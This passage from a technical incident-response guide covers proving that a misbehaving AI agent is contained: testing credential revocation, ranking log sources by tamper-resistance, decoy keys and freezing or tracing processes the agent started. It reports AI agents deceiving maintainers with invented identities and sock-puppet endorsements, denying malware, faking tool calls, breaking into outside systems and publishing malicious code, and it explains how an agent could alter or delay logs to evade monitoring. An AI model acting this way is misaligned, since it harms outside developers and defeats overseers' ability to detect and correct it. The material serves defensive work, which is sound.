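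Responders should test token exchange in the same way, at every service where the agent could exchange one credential for another. They also need to look for credentials the agent created just after the revocation. Leon describes earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys could still create new credentials for about four seconds. Later tests would show that the deleted key is refused, but they would not reveal the new credential. Responders could find it by listing all credentials created up to the end of the residual window.

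Companies often keep an old version of an API running for customers who haven't upgraded, and that version may have its own code for checking credentials. Responders can find old versions in the documentation, the gateway's routing settings and the log of recent traffic, then send the pair of requests to each version. If the control also fails, the version may already be switched off, which the operator should confirm.

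### How many probes are enough

Large services run on many replicas, which are servers doing the same job, and a single probe reaches only one of them. In the trial where Google still accepted 5% of Leon's requests a minute after the deletion, a single probe sent then would have had about a 95% chance of being refused.

If a fraction *p* of replicas still accept the credential, and each probe is equally likely to reach any replica, the chance that *n* probes all miss them is:

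**chance of missing every one = (1 − p)ⁿ**

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| Share of replicas still accepting | Refused probes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 1% of replicas still accept the credential, 299 probes have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only one replica in 1,000 still accepts it, the chance falls to about 26%. The 95% is the chance that the test detects a 1% fault, so it should not go into an incident record as the probability that the agent's access is gone.

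The calculation also requires the probes to be independent, and load balancers often prevent that. A load balancer distributes requests among the replicas, but many use a cookie or the client's network address to keep each client on one replica. All 299 probes from one machine may then reach the same replica. If they do, and 1% of replicas are out of date, the chance of catching one is 1%, the same as with a single probe. Sending 30 probes from each of ten machines gives only ten independent draws, which raises the chance to about 10%.

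Responders can reduce the problem by opening a new connection for each probe, discarding cookies and using several network addresses. If the log records which replica handled each request, they can count the replicas they reached.

Testing each replica directly is better than sending random probes. Direct testing covers all the replicas of a 50-replica service in 50 requests, while random probes would need 149 for a 95% chance of finding a single faulty one. The operator has to supply the full list of replicas, and responders should repeat the test if the service later adds servers from an old template. Responders also need to know which component checks the credential. If a gateway in front of the replicas does it, they should test each copy of the gateway, because the servers behind it may accept any request that reaches them. Sending a made-up token directly to one of those servers is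 a quick way to find out whether it checks credentials.

Customers of a public cloud usually can't send requests to specific replicas, so they have to wait and send probes from several places. Leon sent requests from machines in three Google regions at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% succeeded from the eastern United States, 60% from western Europe and 32% from south-east Asia. Over the whole test, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from each of the other two regions. A team probing only from Singapore would have underestimated how widely the key still worked. Google reopened Leon's report on 22 May 2026 and is treating the delay as an urgent bug, so these figures may improve.

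Large numbers of probes can also trigger the 429 response. GitHub warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while rate limited. A ban would make every later probe fail, so responders should spread out the probes and include a control at regular intervals.

### When responders have no copy of the secret

Sometimes responders know that a credential exists but don't have it. An attacker may have derived a token on another machine, or the agent may have created a key that its system displayed only once. Responders can then create a substitute credential of the same kind, check that it works, revoke it in the same way and try it again. A refusal shows that the revocation method works at that system, but not that someone applied it to the right credential. If the system keeps its own list of credentials, responders can partly check this by matching the original credential's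 identifier against the list.

If the agent or an attacker tried the credential again after it was revoked, the log may show whether the system refused it, which is direct evidence. Responders can search GitHub's audit log by a token's hash, which they may be able to get from an earlier entry even if they never had the token. Finding no later use is much weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody tried the credential.

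Responders may know only that an administrator has changed a database password. This usually disables the old password, but some databases, such as MySQL, can keep it valid alongside the new one during a changeover. The database administrator can check for this without knowing either password.

After a signing key is stolen, responders who still have the private key can test whether a system trusts it by signing a token with it that permits only one harmless request. If the system refuses this token but accepts an otherwise identical one signed with the new key, it has stopped trusting the stolen key. Responders should sign the test token on an isolated machine and destroy the token after the test.

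### Systems that belong to another company

A team can usually test its own credential with an ordinary request to the supplier, but it needs the supplier's permission to send hundreds of probes or try to reach individual servers. If the agent found somebody else's credential, as OpenAI's agents did with the 14 Hugging Face logins, the responders have no right to use it even for a test, and in many countries doing so could be a crime. They should report the credential to the company that issued it and let that company run the test.

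Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that US federal agencies don't always have the visibility they need into the outside services they buy. They expect a provider and its customer to coordinate on logging and incident response in nearly all cases. For a containment check, the customer should ask for written confirmation with log extracts, covering:

- the credential's identifier or hash, and the time of revocation with its time zone
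- the last request the system accepted with the credential, and the first it refused
- the regions, services and API versions that refuse it
- any open sessions, and any credentials created with it
- how the provider tested the refusal, and whether a control succeeded

A supplier's statement that it has revoked the token is no better evidence than a green tick in a console. Log extracts are better because they record what the receiving system did, and the customer can compare them with its own records. But the supplier chooses the extracts and may miss something. The customer can partly check the supplier's search by sending one agreed probe and asking the supplier to find it in the log without telling it the exact time.

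### When the probe itself could do harm

Testing a credential by sending it to a system can expose a secret that the agent's owner still needs to protect. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log the address. Responders should put the token in the request's authorization header, use an encrypted connection and keep the token out of the command history. If the agent was an administrator on the receiving system, it may have installed something there that records passwords. Instead of sending the credential, the operator can compare its fingerprint with the system's records, although this doesn't confirm that the system refuses the credential.

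Repeated failed logins may lock an account. Payroll uses the same database account as the billing agent, so a lock would stop payroll. Refusals during a lock also wouldn't show that the old password has been revoked, since it might work again once the lock expires. Before testing, responders should find out how many failures trigger a lock and stay well below that number, counting any the agent has already caused. If the limit is too low to test every replica, the administrator can check that each one has the new password record.

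Some credentials allow no harmless requests to test with. For example, a payment key might only be able to issue refunds. A provider's test mode often uses separate keys, so a refusal there doesn't show whether the live key still works. Responders could try to refund a transaction that doesn't exist, but only after the provider has confirmed that such a request cannot move money. Otherwise, they should ask the provider to test the key on its side and record the result as the provider's confirmation, not as the result of their own test.

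## Collecting evidence the agent could not have altered

Responders learn about a supplier's confirmation, a refused probe or a database with no activity through records. If the agent could delete lines from the document gateway's log, the absence of successful requests there would be little evidence that it had lost access. Responders therefore have to work out what the agent could have done to each record before they rely on it.

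### A test for independence

Responders can take each credential on the inventory, and each host the agent controlled, and ask whether it could have:

1. changed the record, by editing or deleting entries or adding false ones
2. stopped or delayed its delivery to the place where responders read it
3. altered what responders see when they open it, for example by adding a filter to a dashboard

A source is an independent channel only if every answer is no. The answers depend on how a company sets up its systems, so the same product can pass at one company and fail at another.

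Suppose the billing agent logs in to a database with a password, and the database writes its audit log to a file on its own server. If the agent's account can change billing tables but can't open that file, the agent could not have used the account to alter the log. It could have done so if the database kept the log in an ordinary table that the account could write to.

The code-repository key is easier to misjudge because many companies keep their logging settings in a code repository, and a deployment system applies each change automatically. If the billing agent's key let it change those settings, the agent could have switched off logging without signing in to the logging system. Responders should check which files the key let the agent change, and look for changes to those files in the code host's own log.

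An agent can also delay a record without altering any entry. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, delivers its files to storage that the customer chooses. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, if CloudTrail can't reach that storage, it keeps trying for 30 days. An agent that can change the storage permissions could therefore keep evidence from responders for weeks.

Responders should query the raw log entries rather than rely on a saved dashboard, which may have a filter that nobody remembers adding. They should run the query from a clean machine, using a new account that the agent has never had access to.

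Even a log that passes contains some text that the sender typed, such as the program name, and that text can be false.

### Ranking the usual sources

In the ranking below, sources that normally pass the test come before those that normally fail it. Sources that pass rank higher the more directly they record whether a system accepted the credential.

| Rank | Source | When the agent could tamper with it | What it can show |
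|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log kept by a third party, such as the code host | After breaking into that company | Whether the third party's system accepted the credential |
| 2 | Log of a downstream system the company runs | With administrator rights there | Whether the system accepted the credential, and what its holder did |
| 3 | Issuer's log | With administrator rights at the issuer | Sign-ins, and tokens issued or refused |
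| 4 | Network flow records | With control of the network equipment or its settings | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much |
| 5 | Sensor on the agent's host | With administrator rights on the host | Processes and connections on that host |
| 6 | Agent platform's dashboard | By making the scaffolding report false data | What the scaffolding reported |
| 7 | Agent's transcript | By writing false text or faking a tool call | What the model received and produced |

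A third party's log ranks first because nobody at the agent's company should be able to edit it, and so neither should an agent using credentials it found there. However, the third party often provides only extracts. A company that can get only a one-line summary from its supplier may reasonably trust its own database log more. The third party's log also no longer ranks first if the agent broke into the third party's systems, as agents did at Hugging Face.

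The issuer's log is good evidence that the agent obtained no new tokens, but much weaker evidence that downstream systems refuse the old ones. Google notes that its login audit for Workspace, its office software, records each sign-in but not which system the person used. When a downstream system checks a self-contained token without contacting the issuer, the issuer's log has no record of the check.

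Flow records are summaries of network connections that a router or a cloud provider's network makes outside the agent's machine. They can be harder to tamper with than the issuer's log, but they show only addresses, times and amounts of data, which may not be enough to tell whether the database refused a request. A 40-megabyte reply is probably not a refusal, but a short one could be either a refusal or a single customer's bill. Flow records are more useful for spotting a background upload that needs no credential. They cover only the company's own network, so they do not show an attacker at home using a copied token.

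If an agent gains control of its host, events that a sensor there had already sent to another system are still good evidence. Later events are doubtful because an agent with administrator rights can stop the sensor or feed it false data.

A dashboard run by an outside vendor may be safe from editing, but it still displays whatever the scaffolding sends. The transcript comes last because the agent produces so much of it. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, so even the record of commands can be false. But the transcript is often the most detailed source and the only one that includes the model's reasoning, so responders should read it for leads.

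The US agencies' practices list four monitoring layers: the model, the harness (or scaffolding), the host and the network. Parnes criticises the list for omitting identity records such as OAuth grants and API tokens. The criticism seems fair for a company that uses agents in its daily work, because the issuer's log is better evidence about credentials than anything recorded at those four layers.

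### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned of an attack by agents it was evaluating. The alert came from monitoring outside the agents' control. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

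On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

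The monitoring detected the Tor connection but not the malicious code. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so a visit to GitHub would not have looked suspicious. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alert, and AISI says that real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline of the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. GitHub's records would show two accounts agreeing, which can mislead anyone who assumes that two accounts mean two people, even if the records are complete and unaltered.

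AISI found most of the rest by reading transcripts afterwards. The full set contained 212,840 messages, according to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* by Chaos Labs, a risk-management software company. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

One Mythos 5 agent posted a GitHub access token on a public page, where agents in other runs that were supposed to be separate found it and took over the account. GPT-5.6 Sol also used the account, then registered with six outside services, including some that give a private machine a public address. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four Mythos 5 runs used similar services. AISI says the Tor traffic first triggered its alert, so the monitoring apparently missed these other connections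 or nobody acted on them.

After reviewing the 122 runs, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews. Transcripts, the least trustworthy type of source in the ranking, therefore provided most of the findings, though only after a more trustworthy source had revealed the problem. AISI found no attempts by the agents to attack its own systems, so the monitoring faced an easy test in that respect.

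An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine contrasts AISI's one-hour containment with a case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent accessed non-public government files on 18 June and the agency responsible heard about it on 10 September. The comparison slightly favors AISI because the hour is counted from the alert, not from the first unsanctioned action. Ending the runs also could not disable a GitHub token that anyone could have copied from a public page, and AISI needed GitHub's help to deal with the material left on GitHub.

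AISI plans an independent review by METR, which also examined the OpenAI incident. Until that review is done, AISI's own account is the main evidence. Willison, iTnews and Chaos Labs add details from AISI's technical report but don't independently confirm it.

### Keeping a copy out of reach

Companies can make most logs more trustworthy by sending a copy to an account that different people administer. The sending system should be able to add entries to that account but not read, change or delete them. The account's administrators also need logins that don't go through the identity provider everyone else uses, because an agent that controls that provider could sign in as one of them.

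Collecting some of this evidence takes only a change of settings. Google's *OAuth log events* explains that Workspace customers can send Google's cloud logging service their records of access by outside apps, and control how those records are stored there. But customers have to opt in, and the copy can't include entries that the agent stopped the original system from sending.

Transcripts need extra care because they may contain passwords and personal data, and every copy gives attackers another place to steal them from. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that participants in NIST's May workshop raised the conflict between keeping prompts for investigators and protecting the sensitive data in them. NIST may update its log-management guidance for AI incidents but has set no deadline.

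Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. With the strictest settings, even an administrator can't remove a file early. Some products also have a looser mode in which anyone with a special permission can lift the lock, so responders need to check which mode was on and who had that permission. They should also list every version of each file, because a product may let someone hide a locked file from the normal view. Locked files can still contain false entries, because the lock preserves whatever was written.

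**Hash-chained records** can expose changes, though they don't prevent them. Each entry has a hash, or fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. A toy chain could start from 100 and calculate each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of rows that a database query returned, and keeping the last three digits.

| Query | Rows returned | Fingerprint | Rows after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
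|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 712 | 12 | 712 |
| 2 | 950 | 934 | 5 | 989 |
| 3 | 8 | 546 | 8 | 931 |
| 4 | 30 | 852 | 30 | 547 |

Suppose the agent took 950 customer records with query 2 and edits the log to show 5. If it changes only that number, anyone who recalculates query 2's fingerprint gets 989, but the log has 934. If it also replaces 934 with 989, query 3's fingerprint no longer matches, because it should now be 931. The agent has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change.

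An agent with write access to the whole log can do this because the rule is public. The rewritten log is consistent and ends in 547. Only someone who saved the original final fingerprint, 852, where the agent couldn't reach it will notice the change. They can also use the saved value to detect that an agent has deleted the last entry, which would leave a valid chain ending in 546.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256. With the toy rule, a forger could easily adjust another row count to get back to 852, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

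An agent can rewrite anything logged since the system last sent a fingerprint to a separate account without being caught. Sending the latest fingerprint every minute instead of every hour shortens that window from an hour to a minute. The chain also can't be used to detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a password or key with no legitimate use, left where an intruder is likely to look. Any attempt to use it raises an alert. The company could have planted a cloud key in the same storage folder as the old migration script where the billing agent got a database password. An agent or attacker trying every key in the folder would then have set off the alert.

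A key planted as a trap should be valid but have no permissions. A made-up or deleted key may not work, because CloudTrail omits S3 requests with invalid credentials. The alert has to go somewhere the agent can't reach. The list of planted keys has to be kept out of its reach too, because an agent that finds the list can avoid them all.

The alert arrives after a delay. Tracebit, a company that sells such decoys, says its systems process an event within seconds of receiving it, and that most of the delay comes from waiting for CloudTrail to deliver it. An attacker could try several real keys in that time.

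Planted credentials are still useful after responders have revoked everything. If someone stole the storage folder's contents in March and tries the planted key in May, the alert shows that somebody is working through the stolen files. An alert doesn't show that the agent has regained access, and it could even come from an employee who found the key and tried it. But the team has to investigate it before they can say the incident is over. A planted key that nobody tries is weak evidence of safety, because an intruder may have recognised it as planted or never opened the folder.

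### A separate place for responders to talk

An agent with access to company email or chat could read the responders' plans and create a new account before they revoke the old one. It could also forge messages. For example, a fake note from a database administrator saying that the old password no longer works might persuade a busy team to skip testing it.

The AISI incident shows this concern is realistic. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to delay the second account's endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The maintainer wasn't fooled, but a responder who expects good news from a colleague may be less suspicious.

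Responders should therefore have a separate communication system that doesn't use the company's normal logins. They need to set it up before an incident, because an invitation sent through a compromised mailbox could let the agent in too. Each person should confirm their identity in person or by phone, using a number from a list that the agent couldn't edit. The system is also not secure if anyone uses it on a device that the agent controls.

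The billing agent has no email access, but it can read files through the document gateway. If responders keep their incident notes there, the agent may be able to read them until the gateway refuses the agent's token. Information about the incident can also leak through less obvious channels, such as ticketing systems, shared calendars, and AI assistants that take notes in meetings. Suppliers should also send log extracts through a separate system that the agent cannot access, because it might otherwise edit them in transit.

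### What an empty log can mean

At 16:10 the responders search the cloud storage log for the billing agent's role session and find nothing after 14:00. The empty result could mean that the agent has done nothing since then, that the log is running late, or that someone has disabled the sensor that feeds it. Even a real stop in activity can be unrelated to containment. At Hugging Face, traffic dropped a day before anyone cut the agents' access.

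Delays are common, and the major providers rarely promise a maximum:

- CloudTrail typically delivers an entry in about 5 minutes on average, without a guarantee, according to AWS.
- Microsoft's *Log data ingestion time in Azure Monitor* gives an average of 20 seconds to 3 minutes for its cloud monitoring service. For activity and resource logs, Microsoft gives a range of 30 seconds to 20 minutes.
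- Microsoft's audit records for services such as Exchange and Teams are typically available after 60 to 90 minutes, going by a Microsoft statement quoted in a forum thread that antnovo started.
- Panther's *Why do I experience delays in parsing Google Workspace events* says that Google can take minutes or even days to release an event. In the security company's example, from 2022, the delay was about two and a half hours.

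Logs can take much longer to reach a newly connected security tool. Microsoft tells customers to expect about 24 hours for data from Entra, and up to three days if they send the logs to a Log Analytics workspace. A team that connects its tools only after an incident starts may therefore have to read the logs in Microsoft's console for the first day or more.

Tools that combine logs from several services add their own delays. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* explains that its collection runs on a schedule and deliberately lags behind the present to catch late data. An event normally keeps its original timestamp even if it arrives an hour later. A search for activity between 16:00 and 16:10 can therefore return nothing at 16:10 but find events when run again at 17:30, so responders have to repeat it.

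Changes to the logging settings create another kind of gap. AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail* explains that the old configuration applies until a change has spread everywhere. CloudTrail may therefore miss some of what happens just after responders switch logging back on, though it may also record some of an agent's actions just after the agent switches logging off.

An old log can also be empty because the service has deleted the entries. Parnes says logs are typically kept for 90 days and notes that OpenAI told the Australian authorities about its agent's intrusion after 84 days. With 90-day retention, they would have had six days left to save the earliest entries. Google keeps OAuth token events for six months. Copying logs to longer-lasting storage at the start of an incident is much less trouble than losing them.

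### Test events

Responders can tell whether a log channel is idle or broken by regularly sending a harmless event through it. For example, a clean machine could use a dedicated test account to request an old file from cloud storage every five minutes. If the requests appear in the log, the channel is working. If they stop appearing, responders can't treat the absence of other entries as evidence until they know why.

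The test has to follow the same path as the activity that responders are looking for. Finding a successful request from one region in the log doesn't show that the log records refused requests from another. The agent shouldn't be able to recognise the test events, or it could let them reach the log and block everything else. Varying their timing and making them look like ordinary requests helps.

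Test events also let responders measure delivery delays instead of relying on an average. If events sent between 15:00 and 16:00 took between 4 and 11 minutes to arrive, a search at 16:10 that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened at 16:05. Once a test event sent at 16:15 has arrived, responders have more reason to believe that the period before it was quiet. They should still wait at least 11 minutes, and preferably longer, because cloud services can deliver events out of order.

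Short interruptions can fall between two tests. If a sensor stops for 2 minutes and the tests are 10 minutes apart, there is a 20% chance that a test falls within the interruption. Testing every minute would catch it, but would create more log entries to store and filter out.

### When two channels fail together

A team that uses two channels will miss fewer events, but how many fewer depends on whether the channels fail for the same reasons. Suppose the database log and the network flow records each miss 10% of relevant events. If their failures are independent, both miss the same event only 1% of the time:

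**0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01**

Now suppose a fifth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as a collecting server that handles both logs. The shared cause makes both channels miss 2% of events. Each also misses another 8% for separate reasons, so the chance that both miss an event is about 2.6%:

**0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264**

Out of 10,000 events, the team would miss about 264 instead of 100. Adding a third channel that uses the same collecting server would only reduce the number missed to about 205, compared with 10 for three fully independent channels.

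Removing shared causes is therefore usually better than improving each channel separately. Halving the shared failures, from 2% to 1%, reduces the combined figure to about 1.6%, compared with about 2.2% from halving each channel's separate failures, from 8% to 4%. Responders can look for shared causes by tracing each log from its source to where they read it, noting every server, account and administrator on the way.

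A team can roughly check whether the two channels fail independently by sending 1,000 test events through both. Both channels should miss the same 10 or so events if their failures are independent, and about 26 if a fifth of the failures are shared. But these figures only describe accidental failures. An agent with the password to the collecting server can make both channels miss everything it does, however well they performed in tests.

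## Accounting for every process the agent started

By 16:10 the responders may have good evidence that every system refuses the billing agent's six credentials. Those refusals don't stop work already under way, such as a background upload that needs no credential. To support the third statement of the containment claim, that nothing the agent started is still running, the responders therefore need a separate inventory of what it started and evidence that each item has ended.

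### Where derived processes live

Responders usually stop an agent by ending one program or the container around it. That ends the work inside, but something outside may keep running other work the agent started.

| Derived process | What keeps it going | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Child process (another program on the same machine) | The operating system | The machine's process list |
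| Sub-agent | Its own program, often on another machine | Scaffolding settings, the model provider's usage log |
| Container | The container service | That service's list and audit log |
| Timed job | A scheduler | Schedules on every machine and cloud account |
| Queued task | The program that works through the queue | The queue and that program's log |
| Cloud function (code a cloud provider runs on demand) | A trigger, such as a new file | Lists of functions and triggers |
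| Build pipeline | The next code change | The code host's audit log and the build history |
| Code on another organisation's machine | That organisation | Its owner's records |
| File or note | The next agent that reads it | Storage logs, shared memory, message boards |

Suppose the billing agent put 200 invoice emails in a queue at 13:58 and the responders stopped the agent at 14:00. The mail program sends queued emails with its own credential, so it keeps sending them until the queue is empty, even if the responders revoke the agent's credentials.

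Files and notes are easy to leave off the list because they do nothing until an agent reads them. OpenAI's later agents got their administrator token from key material that earlier agents had left in a cache. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes sample playbooks for attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory. Parnes also recommends searching for published packages and for webhooks, which are standing instructions for a service to contact an address when something happens.

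A team should decide before an incident how much "stop the agent" covers. According to Lane's summary of Piszczek's essay, "revoke this agent" could mean one token, one run, every sub-agent or everything the run created. Only the last is enough for a containment claim. The claim also has to cover copies of the agent, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI found still running on 29 July. Nobody can recall a sent email, so its recipients belong on the list of people to notify.

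### Following processes on one machine

Linux records which process started each one, called its parent, so responders can begin with the agent and follow these links to its children and grandchildren. The links break easily, because when a parent exits, its children keep running and Linux gives them a new parent, usually the first process on the machine. After that, a child's parent link no longer leads to the agent. The child also doesn't look suspicious among the dozens of ordinary services on the machine, because background services have started this way for decades.

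Control groups solve this problem. Administrators mostly use them to limit the memory and processor time a set of programs can use, but control groups also keep track of descendants. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. A process doesn't change groups when its parent exits, so if the operator started the agent in its own group, any detached descendants are still in that group.

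Responders work with a group through a few small files:

| Step | File | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | cgroup.freeze | Halts the group and its subgroups. It can take a moment, and is complete when "frozen" in cgroup.events reads 1 |
| List | cgroup.procs | Covers only the group itself, so responders have to read the file in each subgroup too |
| Kill | cgroup.kill | Ends everything in the group and its subgroups, including processes that are just starting |
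| Confirm empty | cgroup.events | "populated" reads 0 when the group and its subgroups have no live processes |

The operator has to set up the group before the agent starts. Heo notes that moving a process to another group leaves its existing descendants where they were. A responder who creates a group during the incident and moves the agent into it would freeze the agent but not the processes it had already started. Many Linux systems give each background service its own group automatically, so an agent that runs as a service may already have one.

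An agent with administrator rights on the machine can move processes out of its group, and a process that leaves a frozen group starts running again. An ordinary user can do this only with write access to the process list of a group above both the old group and the new one. If the agent had administrator rights, it is safer to treat every process on the machine as part of the group. Responders can pause a virtual machine from the system that hosts it, provided the agent had no access to that system.

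Even a well-kept group covers only processes that descend from the agent. If the agent asks the machine's container service for a new container, the service starts it in a different group. The same happens when a scheduler runs a job that the agent added. "Populated 0" can then be correct while the agent's container is running on the same machine. The group also excludes any processes the agent started on other machines.

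### Freeze, list, preserve, kill, confirm

The order of these steps matters, because an agent can start new processes while responders are counting the old ones. Suppose they list the billing agent's processes before freezing them:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Responders list processes 501 to 505 |
| 14:02:11 | Process 503 starts process 506 |
| 14:02:12 | Responders kill 501 to 505 |
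| 14:02:20 | Responders check that all five have ended, and they have |

Process 506 is still running. The final check can't reveal it, because the responders checked only the processes on their list.

If they freeze the group first, process 503 can't start anything afterwards. If it started 506 a moment earlier, 506 is in the group too and appears on the list. A new process can still arrive while the freeze is taking effect, so responders should wait until "frozen" reads 1 before they list anything. The full procedure is:

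1. **Freeze** the agent's processes, and switch off any schedule, trigger or restart rule that could create more.
2. **List** everything in the group and its subgroups, with start times.
3. **Preserve** the memory, the disk and the settings the agent ran with, in a place it could not reach.
4. **Kill** the whole group, not the listed processes one at a time.
5. **Confirm** that the group is empty, and look again a few minutes later in case something has restarted it.

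A team could skip the first three steps and still empty the group, because the kill command handles processes that start at the last moment. But the team would lose the processes' memory, which may hold the addresses of other machines, the names of sub-agents and the credentials the processes use. These are often the best leads for finding work running elsewhere.

According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for preserving model checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected tool calls. They also call for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. An automatic shutdown can destroy some of the evidence within seconds, while an automatic freeze stops the agent's own processes just as fast and leaves their memory intact.

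A frozen process keeps its database locks, so freezing the billing agent could delay payroll while someone copies its memory. Freezing also leaves jobs on other machines running. If one of those jobs is deleting files, responders should stop it immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

### Kubernetes and cloud accounts

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, in units called pods. An agent with the right permissions can create a Deployment, which tells Kubernetes to keep a certain number of pods running. If responders kill one of these pods, Kubernetes soon replaces it, so they have to delete the Deployment itself. By default this removes its pods too, but there is an option to leave them running, so responders should check that the pods are gone.

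Each pod has an ownership record that identifies the object it belongs to, and responders can follow these records up to the Deployment. The records don't show who requested the Deployment, but the cluster's audit log, if enabled, records the identity behind each request. The log attributes the pods themselves to Kubernetes' own software, because the agent never requested them individually.

Suppose the billing agent created a Deployment of three pods and a timed job that has run four times. A search of the audit log for the agent's identity finds two entries, one for the Deployment and one for the job. The ownership records link those two objects to the three pods and, if Kubernetes hasn't cleaned them up, the four runs. Responders need both the audit log and the ownership records, but anyone allowed to edit an object can usually change its ownership record, so the ownership records may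 fail the test for an independent channel.

Cloud audit logs similarly tie a new virtual machine, function or schedule to the identity that created it, which for the billing agent is its cloud role session. But when an automatic scaling service adds a machine, the log lists that service as the creator. Many logs also record the creation of a queue or function but not each message or run, unless the customer has requested and paid for more detail. Responders have to search every region and account where the agent could create anything, including those the company never uses.

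Responders have to freeze a cloud account in several steps because no single command does it. Denying all actions to the agent's role stops it from creating more resources, but any virtual machine already running will keep running. They also have to suspend scheduled jobs, set the limit on simultaneous function runs to zero, stop the programs that process queues and pause virtual machines. They can then list what exists, copy the disks and delete the resources. Audit entries may arrive late, so a list made from them at 14:10 may omit a resource the agent created at 13:59.

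ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop also discussed how to trace work across several connected agents. Ownership records and audit logs provide part of that trace, but neither tracks a task from one company's agent to another's.

### Balancing what started against what ended

Once responders have a list, they can treat it like a set of accounts:

**recorded as created = confirmed ended + named survivors**

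A process is unexplained if the responders have neither evidence that it ended nor a decision to keep it, and the third statement remains unproven until no unexplained processes are left. Suppose the responders' records show 47 derived processes. They have evidence that 43 have ended, and they have decided to keep two. The other two are unexplained, perhaps a container with no record of its end and a cloud function that somebody thinks a colleague deleted.

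A named survivor is a process that responders know is still running. Its entry should give its identifier, the person responsible for it, why it's still running and the credentials it holds. For the billing agent, this might be a ledger backup that the agent restarted at the finance team's request. If the team keeps it, somebody should check that the agent didn't change what it does, and responders then have to list it as an exception in the containment claim. It would be better to stop it and have an engineer start a clean copy.

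"Confirmed ended" requires evidence from the system that ran the process, not just a record that somebody sent a kill command. For a control group, the evidence is the "populated 0" reading. For a virtual machine, it is the cloud provider's record that the machine has terminated. For a queued task, it is the queue's record that someone removed the task before it ran. A task that finished before anyone could remove it has also ended, but somebody has to deal with its effects.

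Responders have to match each process's recorded start to its own recorded end, because the totals can agree by accident. A container that stopped, restarted and stopped again can add two ends to the count, which can hide that another process has none. Linux also reuses process numbers, so each entry needs the machine, the process number and the start time. Responders should also look for anything running under the agent's identity with no record of its creation. If they find something, the list is incomplete, and they should find out why before adding it.

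### Estimating what both lists missed

An account can balance and still omit processes that nobody recorded. If responders have two separate lists of the same processes, they can estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates roughly what share of the population they caught the first time.

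Suppose the audit log shows 40 processes, the network records show 35, and 28 appear in both. The network records therefore include 28 of the 40 in the audit log, or 70%. If they also include 70% of all the agent's processes, then 35 is 70% of the total:

**estimated total = (40 × 35) ÷ 28 = 50**

The two lists together contain 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different processes, so about three are missing. With numbers this small, the usual margin of error runs from zero to about seven missing processes.

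The calculation only works if appearing on one list makes a process no more or less likely to appear on the other. If both lists tend to miss the same processes, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the agent also started ten processes in a cloud region where the company had turned on neither kind of record. The counts would still be 40, 35 and 28, giving an estimate of 50, but the true total would be 60.

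A weakness shared by both lists can distort the estimate even more than a complete blind spot. For example, an agent might start 100 processes, half of which run for hours and half for a few seconds. If each list catches 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones, each shows 50 processes, with 34 in both, and the formula gives a total of about 74. The responders have seen 66, so they would think they had missed about eight when they had missed 34. An agent that tries to hide its work could have a similar effect, because it would probably avoid both kinds of record.

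The estimate can also be too high. If the audit log identifies a container by name and the network records identify it by address, a responder may not notice that two entries refer to the same container. The responder then counts less overlap between the two sources, which raises the estimated total.

For these reasons, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Responders should keep searching if it is well above the number of processes seen, but a match is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Responders also can't record three estimated processes as survivors, because nobody knows what they are.

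### The package that ran on 15 other systems

Responders can't freeze or kill a process on somebody else's machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

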